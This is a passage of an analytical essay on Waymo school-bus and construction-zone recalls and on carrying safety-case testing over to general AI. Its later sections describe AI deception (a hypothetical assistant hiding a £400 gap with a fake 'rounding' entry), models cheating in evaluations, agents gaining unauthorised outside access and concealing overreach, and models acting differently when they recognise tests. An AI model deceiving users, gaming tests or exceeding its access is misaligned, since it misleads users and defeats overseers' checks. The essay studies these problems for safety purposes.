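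According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency opened an investigation on 17 October after learning of an incident in Atlanta from a media report. A Waymo car had stopped, then driven around the front of a school bus near students who were getting off. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before. At that rate, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in the eight weeks between the first known event and the completed correction.

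The Austin school district documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The district asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, and on 24 November NHTSA asked the company whether it would (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo refused and said it believed its software fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). It filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December.

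The violations continued, including one in Austin on 12 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus. The car sent remote staff the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

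On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall remedy had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo completed the correction. NHTSA has not yet reached a finding. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the total number of incidents is not public. But if NHTSA counted the 12 incidents that led to citations, at least 13 others must have followed the correction.

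Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and the figure means little without the number of stopped school buses the cars met. NHTSA had asked for that number for each vehicle in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

#### What failed

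Waymo designed its cars to stop for school buses, so the value was sound. The requirement failed because it let the aim of keeping out of a priority vehicle's way override the duty to stay stopped. This weakness did no visible harm until a change elsewhere in the software exposed it. If the requirement had ranked staying stopped strictly higher, as a rulebook can, a wrong prediction would not have set the car moving.

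Testing before release also missed the fault, and the software reached the public. A simulation that included long stops and required the vehicle to stay stopped might have caught it. Monitoring after release worked better, detecting the first known event and the rising rate. But Waymo's response was incomplete. The recall report mentions no restriction on driving near school buses before the correction arrived.

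The January incident had a different cause, so changing the order of priorities would not have prevented it. The car stopped and sent a sensible question, but a single wrong answer led it to pass the bus. A better requirement would be for the car to stay stopped while its sensors detect flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and for any conflict between the sensors and the answer to go to a second person. A tester could check this by deliberately giving the wrong answer.

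Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board also reviewed how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. That rate helps estimate the risk, but it is a poor standard for acceptable conduct. The UN rules refer to competent and careful drivers, and the five people who drove past the bus in Austin did not meet that description.

### Waymo cars in construction zones

The second case began in Phoenix in April 2026. The first two rows of the table draw on NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo also submitted, and the others draw on Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

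| Dates in 2026 | Entries into closed freeway lanes | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars dealt with closures |
| 18 May | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles, updated the software, and began to resume freeway service on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Kept freeway service running |
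| 9 November | 3 | Stopped freeway trips nationwide after California's ban, and recalled 4,488 vehicles |

The cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and between cones marking a closed lane in the Bay Area. Waymo said the May events happened because the ADS either failed to recognise the construction zone or wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The June software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car down when it might be in one.

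The day after the November entries, according to Rivers, a Waymo car tried to overtake police holding back traffic on a freeway and briefly drove onto the shoulder. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the department's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety", based on repeated entries into zones where people were working. The department noted that the entries came after restrictions and corrective action for the May events. The ban will remain until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action.

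Waymo then stopped all freeway trips, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). On 20 November, it announced the new recall over closed freeway lanes and another for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). It had already corrected the hand-signal fault, but by 30 November it had no final remedy for the closed-lane fault. It reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn entries into closed lanes.

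#### What failed

Again, the value was sound, since cars should stay away from road workers. Much as with the school buses, the requirement failed because the software gave another aim too much priority. Testing did not show that the cars could recognise closures as they appeared on real roads or, after June, that the new software had solved the problem.

Waymo's Field Safety Committee met the day after the events of 19 April, and again the day after those of 18 May. But several cars made the same mistake on the same day, so even a one-day response was too slow. A useful requirement would be for the company to route the rest of the fleet around a closure within five minutes of the first car entering it.

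The clearest failure was deciding when to resume. Waymo lifted its restrictions twice, and both times cars entered closed lanes again. In the autumn, it kept the service running while cars entered closed lanes eight more times. Waymo does not publish its safety targets, so outsiders can't tell whether those entries breached one. They also can't judge the June remedy from the recall report, which says cars will "more appropriately prioritize" construction zones but gives no pass condition.

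The autumn figures give a rough idea of how much evidence California might ask for. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes 11 times in 40 days. At that rate, the fleet would still have about a 5% chance of going 11 days without an entry, so a week without one is weak evidence of improvement. To show a tenfold improvement with 95% confidence, the fleet would need about 109 days of similar driving without an entry, and more in practice because entries come in clusters. According to KQED, the order covers testing as well as operation. If that includes cars with a trained driver on board, the evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks or other states.

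### Federal tests of driving competence

NHTSA wants to test for problems like these directly. It plans to ask the public and the industry which "behavioral competencies" an automated vehicle needs, and develop tests to measure them. In a Bloomberg interview republished by Claims Journal, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said officials aim to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. He wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a paper NHTSA submitted to the UN experts in October 2026 lists work zones and behavioral competencies among possible chapters of its voluntary guidance.

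The usual objection to official tests is that manufacturers will design to them. Suppose the test uses a bus whose stop arm stays out for 20 seconds. A car that waited 25 seconds and then drove on would pass the test every time, but it might drive past a real bus while a child in a wheelchair was still boarding. An honest developer could make the same mistake by tuning the software only until it passed.

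NHTSA could reduce this risk by publishing the pass conditions and each parameter's range, then drawing the exact values at random on the day of the test. The test would still be objective, because anyone could check the result against the published conditions. Manufacturers would know what their cars had to do, although they would lose some of the certainty that Morrison wants.

Random tests still can't establish a very low failure rate. A car that wrongly passes one stopped bus in ten has less than a 1% chance of getting through 60 random runs without a failure, but a car that passes one in 100 has a 55% chance. Track tests can therefore screen out incompetent systems but are poor at distinguishing adequate ones from excellent ones. Rarer failures have to be found in simulation or in service, so competency tests would not remove the need for a safety case and monitoring. The tests would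 also have to apply to software updates, because a test of Waymo's cars in July 2025 would have missed the school-bus behaviour, which appeared only with the next month's release.

### The public as subjects of an experiment

If some faults appear only after release, people on the road help to reveal them, whether or not they have agreed to. Eriksson (2026) criticises the European Union's 2022 rules on these grounds in *A Laboratory on the Road*. He argues that regulators cannot fully inspect or verify how an ADS will behave on real roads, so they limit where it may drive, test its overall behaviour in scenarios, and rely on road tests and surveillance after it reaches the market. In his view, this removes the boundary between testing and deployment, the approval process never resolves the uncertainty, and the public become the subjects of an experiment that keeps expanding.

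Waymo's recalls fit this description fairly well. AutoConnectedCar's *Waymo Calls Robotaxis Off Freeways Due to Construction Zone Entries* (2026) lists other recalls for driving into flooded roads and for hitting gates, chains and telephone poles. It concludes that the company repeatedly discovered blind spots only after real incidents. Waymo sees the recalls as evidence that its safety process works. In the spring, it noticed a problem on freeways, withdrew its service there while it worked on a correction, and told regulators before filing the recall.

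Learner drivers also practise on public roads without asking pedestrians for consent. Waiting until autonomous cars are nearly perfect would probably lead to more deaths, as Kalra and Groves's model suggests.

But neither point justifies exposing people to a fault that the company has already found. A learner's mistake affects one car, whereas a software fault can affect thousands. Medical researchers usually need participants' consent, and an independent board can often stop a large trial early. Pedestrians can't realistically sign consent forms, but someone independent of the company could still have the power to stop part of the service.

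The school district in Austin had no such power. It represented the children most at risk, and it asked Waymo for a limited pause at particular times of day. By then, Waymo already knew about the fault and said it had corrected it. Granting the request would have meant providing fewer rides. A regulator could require companies to accept such requests by default, and to resume only after showing that the correction worked, with data that included how many school buses their cars had encountered.

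## What carries over to general AI

Companies that build general-purpose AI models also have to turn ethical expectations into tests. They start from alignment goals, which are statements of how a model should treat the people it works for. One such goal is that an assistant should not deceive its user, which few people would dispute.

Suppose the owner of a small firm asks an AI assistant to reconcile last month's accounts. The books are £400 out and the assistant can't find the reason, so it adds a £400 entry labelled "rounding" and reports that the accounts balance. The report is true, but the owner now believes no money is missing.

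### Defining deception

The developers' own codes cover this case. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, states that Claude should basically never lie or deceive, even through white lies or technically true statements. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, rules out intentional falsehoods by default, along with deliberately withholding facts that would materially change what the user believes.

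Both codes refer to what the model intends, which a tester can't observe. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, avoided this problem when it studied a related behaviour. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as pursuing a goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone.

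A developer could define deception similarly. The assistant deceives the user if its report would lead a reasonable person to a false belief about something important, and its work log shows that the belief is false. The £400 entry meets this definition because the log shows that the assistant created it without a receipt or invoice.

The definition works less well for statements about the outside world. If the assistant gives the wrong tax deadline, a tester may not be able to tell from the log whether it could have given the right one. The tester can ask the question 100 times in neutral words, and another 100 times after remarking that a later date would be convenient. If the assistant is right 98 times with the neutral wording and only 60 times after the remark, ignorance can't explain the difference.

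Reviewers can also disagree about what counts as "reasonable" or "important". If two reviewers read 3,000 transcripts and disagree about 2% of them, they disagree about 60 conversations, while a deception rate of 0.1% would mean only three deceptive conversations. The developer therefore has to agree on worked examples with the reviewers before it can measure such a low rate.

### An acceptable rate

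3,000 representative conversations without a deception would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%, by the same zero-events calculation used earlier for traffic deaths. That rate could still mean up to 100,000 deceptions in 100 million conversations. Somebody who uses the assistant 1,000 times a year could have up to a 63% chance of being deceived at least once that year.

To lower the limit from 100,000 to 100, the developer would need 3 million clean tests. A computer can generate that many conversations, but a person or a program also has to judge each one. If an automated grader detects only half of all deceptions, the limit that a clean result supports is twice as high.

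Representative tests are harder to design for a general assistant than for a car. A car's developer can sample from its operational design domain (ODD), but people ask a general assistant about tax, chemotherapy, divorce and poetry, and a clean record in one of these is weak evidence about the others. The developer can respond by narrowing the safety claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the claims in AI safety cases into types, including claims that hold only under specific constraints. For an assistant that only reconciles accounts in one software package, a random sample of last year's reconciliations would be reasonably representative until the software or the customers changed.

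Nobody has settled what rate would be acceptable, but it surely depends on the harm. Hiding £400 is less serious than hiding a failed safety test. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out that one influential proposal for AI safety cases considers only harm on the scale of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a badly specified goal is a hazard only when the harm reaches that scale.

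Feakins and colleagues also note that existential catastrophes are hard to fit into risk assessments, which usually combine the probability of harm with its severity. The severity of such a catastrophe seems infinite, so even a negligible probability would be too much. They suggest using the ALARP principle, which requires reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But no finite cost is disproportionate to reducing an infinite risk, so it seems somebody would still have to put a finite figure on the harm.

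### Comparing the assistant with people

Regulators can compare a robotaxi with licensed drivers, whose mileage and crashes they roughly know. They have no similar baseline for a general assistant, because no licence covers everything it does and nobody records how often human advisers mislead their clients.

For a single job, the developer could create a baseline by giving qualified bookkeepers the same accounts, with some discrepancies that have no explanation, and counting how many bookkeepers conceal them. People who know they are being watched may behave unusually well, so the baseline would probably be strict.

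For honesty, an honest professional may be a better standard than even a good baseline of average human behavior, much as the UN rules refer to a competent and careful driver. The public gains if robotaxis injure fewer people than human drivers do, but the average person tells white lies, and Anthropic's constitution deliberately asks for more honesty than that. One model also serves millions of people, so a bad habit that would affect a few clients of a human bookkeeper could affect every customer at once. Accountants have professional codes that describe an honest professional, but many of the assistant's other roles have no equivalent.

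### Rules of conduct

Traffic law applies to every car, whoever built it, but each AI company writes its own rules for how its models behave and can revise them. These rules differ from company to company. OpenAI's rule against misleading users is a default that explicit instructions can change, whereas Anthropic treats honesty as close to an absolute constraint.

Within a narrow task, a developer can still write a rule that a computer can check:

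always (the assistant creates an entry without a supporting document → its report lists the entry)

The accounting software could produce the list itself, so that the owner sees the £400 whatever the assistant writes. If the assistant wrote the list instead, it could satisfy the rule by putting the entry on line 312, where nobody would read it. The developer might then require unsupported entries to appear at the top. These rules are useful, but each prevents only one kind of deception in one kind of work, and nobody has listed every way to mislead a person.

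Honesty can also conflict with other instructions. For example, a business may want its assistant to have a human name and personality. Anthropic's constitution allows this, but the assistant must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. A tester can easily check that honesty takes priority by instructing the assistant to claim that it is human, then asking whether it is an AI.

### When an agent can safely stop

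An assistant that only answers questions can usually stop by saying it doesn't know, but an agent (a model that takes actions such as running programs or sending payments) may leave a job half done if it stops.

Suppose an agent is paying 200 invoices and, after 120, finds bank details that look forged. It should stop, but if somebody later restarts the job from the beginning, the firm will pay those 120 invoices twice. The worst moment to stop is between sending a payment and recording it, because that payment then has no record. The agent can avoid this by recording each payment as pending before sending it, so that anyone who takes over can check the pending ones with the bank.

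A developer might set these requirements:

- Before starting, the agent identifies the steps that it can't undo and asks the user to approve them.
- It stops between complete steps, unless a person orders it to stop at once.
- It reports what it has done, what it hasn't done and what it is unsure about.
- If it is unsure what it has done, it makes no further changes, even to tidy up.

The last requirement resembles the lesson of the Cruise collision, in which the car pulled over after misjudging what it had hit. The requirement also needs exceptions, which the developer has to list in advance. For example, an agent that has switched off a firewall to update it should switch it back on before stopping. To test the requirements, a tester can interrupt the agent after each step and ask a bookkeeper to finish the job from the log. The agent passes if every supplier receives exactly one payment.

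Testers should also include impossible tasks. AISI once did so by accident, when it misconfigured a cybersecurity exercise. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own evaluation systems. The attempt failed, but the model should have reported that it could not complete the task. The bookkeeping assistant faced the same choice when it could not explain the missing £400. If its training rewarded only balanced accounts, adding the "rounding" entry would have earned a higher reward than admitting failure.

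### Arguing that a model is honest

Research on safety cases for advanced AI grew quickly after *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) listed sixteen arguments that a developer might use. The paper rated each argument on whether developers could use it soon, how much confidence it could give, and whether it would still work for very powerful systems. No argument got full marks, but one of the highest rated was externalised reasoning, which relies on people or software reading the reasoning that a model writes as it works.

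AISI's results on cheating weaken that argument. The models often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning, and sometimes they considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. They did not reliably admit to it when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

AISI made safety cases a research programme in 2024. Some of its early work argues from inability, meaning that a model is safe because it lacks the skill to do a particular kind of harm. That argument is little use for deception, which needs no unusual skill. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), also from AISI, deals with honesty directly. It imagines an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage the work with false results. The developer would train it through debate, in which AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers. The argument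 then needs four claims:

- The agent has become good at debating.
- An agent that debates well is mostly honest.
- The agent stays honest in use.
- The setting can tolerate some errors.

The step from debating well to being honest is still an open research problem, so the sketch is a plan for an argument and does not yet support a real product.

Anthropic has applied similar reasoning to models in use. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". The misalignment argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has eight main claims, some with narrower claims beneath them, much like a safety case. One is that severe misalignment throughout a model, unknown to the company, is "very unlikely". Another is that safeguards are "somewhat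 likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists.

The strength of this reasoning depends on the probabilities that the words stand for. If "very unlikely" means 5% and the safeguards work 60% of the time, the combined risk is 2%. If it means 1% and the safeguards work 80% of the time, the combined risk is 0.2%. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from a cybersecurity perspective, notes that Anthropic's overall rating for this risk rose from "very low" to "low". Readers need to know how large a change in probability that represents.

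The company reports deal with catastrophes, so they would not cover the missing £400. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, propose a broader structure. "BIG" stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. Their argument balances safety against other ethical principles, integrates the technical and social sides, and is grounded in established safety engineering. It has four parts, which might apply to the bookkeeping assistant as follows:

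| Part of the argument | What it covers | Bookkeeping example |
|---|---|---|
| AI ethics | Trade-offs between principles, and whether the people affected accept them | The owner accepts slower reports in return for full disclosure |
| System safety | Hazards and controls in the whole system | The software lists unsupported entries; a person approves payments |
| Purpose-specific model | Data, requirements and tests for a model with one task | A separate model matches receipts to entries |
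| General-purpose model | Risks of the underlying model, and its safeguards | Tests for deception; outside audits |

Habli and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model can't cause harm on its own, because harm also depends on how and where people use it. This is a good reason to write the safety case for the bookkeeping product as a whole. The argument is less helpful to the model's supplier, which can't foresee every product that others will build with the model. The supplier could publish the model's measured deception rates and the test conditions, and the product's developer would then have to show that those conditions match its own use.

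### When a model recognises a test

Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and pollute less during them. Measurements on ordinary roads helped to expose the deception, which became public in 2015. An AI model could come to behave differently in tests without anyone programming it to, for example if its training rewarded good behaviour mainly in situations that look like tests. In its August report, Anthropic lists as one limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

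This could make the earlier calculation badly wrong. Suppose a model recognises 95% of tests and never deceives in them, but deceives in 1% of all other conversations. It would mistake only 150 of the 3,000 tests for real use, and there is a 22% chance that it would deceive in none of them. The developer would then report a deception rate below 0.1%, but the rate in real use would be 1%, or a million deceptions in 100 million conversations. If the model recognised every test, no number of tests would reveal the problem.

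The developer can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real conversations, with the users' permission. It can then check whether a separate program can tell the tests from real use. If the program does no better than guessing, the model probably can't tell them apart either, although a more capable model might. Auditors should also compare the deception rate in tests with the rate they find in a sample of real work. A large gap would make the test results less reliable, whatever its cause.

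A model can also mistake the real world for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. In a separate exercise, AISI had deliberately enabled internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

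A suitable requirement is that the model stays within the same limits whether or not a situation looks like a test. Testers can run the same task twice in a sealed environment, labelled once as a simulation and once as real, and compare the model's behaviour in the two runs.

### Counting failures in use

Car crashes are easier to detect than deception by an AI system, because they usually leave damage and witnesses. A successfully deceived user is satisfied, so complaints are a poor measure of how often deception happens.

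The nearest equivalent to a crash register is *Documented AI Agent Incidents* from METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. It lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, and scores each for how far the agent overreached and how much it did to conceal its actions. Of these, 25 involve both overreach and concealment. The catalogue is useful for designing tests, but it can't be used to calculate an incident rate, because nobody knows how many incidents went unnoticed or how many tasks agents completed without one.

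Even a company with access to its own records can miss serious incidents. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts for unauthorised access and found three cases. It missed a fourth because the scan left out a set of transcripts that also had internet access. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity.

For a narrow product, the developer can do better with random audits. Suppose an accountant checks 1,000 of the assistant's reconciliations each week, looking for unsupported entries that the report left out. If the safety case allows a rate of 0.1%, the accountant should find one a week on average. An alarm that sounds when the accountant finds four or more in a week would go off by chance about once a year. If an update raised the rate tenfold, the alarm would have a 99% chance of sounding in the first week. The developer should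 then follow the same steps as after a school-bus alarm.

### Outside reviews and public test results

In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's August argument about misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

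The reviewers therefore agreed largely because of what the model could not do, and a more capable model could undermine that reason. Their review was also fairly light, since they worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions.

METR had much more access for two reviews, published in November, of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If the company and a well-informed reviewer can disagree about that, the threshold is not yet clear enough to serve as a pass mark. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic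 redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but it means that outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It has still criticised Anthropic's methods quite sharply in its reviews, which suggests that those ties have not silenced it. The objection about authority is stronger, because a vehicle approval authority in Europe can refuse to approve a car, but METR can only publish its findings, and Anthropic can limit what METR publishes.

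The consequences of a company missing its own threshold also matter. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a complaint that Anthropic's revised safety policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Waymo also allows itself some flexibility when a release misses a target, but California could still bar its cars from freeways.

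An outside body can also run the same tests on several companies' models. When AISI compared models' cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations, every model sometimes tried to cheat. Across developers, more capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI concludes that how a company trains its models substantially affects how much they cheat. The measured rates are lower bounds because the program that checked the transcripts may have missed some attempts.

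This suggests that developers can reduce cheating, although AISI warns that reliably training it away may not be easy. But cheating rates don't measure deception, because an agent can take a forbidden shortcut and tell the user about it, or deceive someone without breaking any explicit rule, as the bookkeeping assistant might deceive the owner. AISI's results also come only from cybersecurity tasks, which can't represent everything people ask agents to do.

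### Whether safety cases transfer

Feakins and colleagues think the method can transfer, but that most AI researchers have borrowed too little of it. Safety engineers begin by listing hazards, then reduce the risk of each one from design through to withdrawal from service. AI safety cases tend to start with a finished model and argue that tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues say that aircraft are safe because of careful engineering decisions throughout development, not just because they don't crash in tests. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) found the same departure from normal practice in an argument that a model cannot scheme (secretly pursue its own goals).

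A proper safety case would also make someone responsible for the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a training method cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. In established safety practice, a named risk owner would have to decide whether to accept that remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

Leveson's objection about confirmation bias also comes up in general AI. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Feakins and colleagues discuss, expects writing safety cases to worsen researchers' thinking and would rather they collected evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, testing hypotheses about risk and publishing as much of their evidence as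 possible. Habli and colleagues support safety cases but acknowledge that robust evidence of their effectiveness is lacking even in established industries.

Both sides want better evidence, and they disagree mainly about whether to build a formal argument before that evidence exists. The developer of the bookkeeping assistant can get most of the evidence it needs from sampled tasks, logs and weekly audits, and a safety case would then help a reviewer find the gaps. But researchers have no agreed measurement to support the claim that a general model has no serious hidden misalignment. A safety case diagram with that claim at the top could easily give false confidence, especially to readers who see only the summary.

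A company could still publish the unfinished argument with the unsupported claims marked, without concluding that the model is acceptably safe. Meanwhile, it could write full safety cases for products with a limited task and let others inspect the work. If the accounting software always shows the owner of the small firm the £400, she does not need proof that the model is honest about everything.
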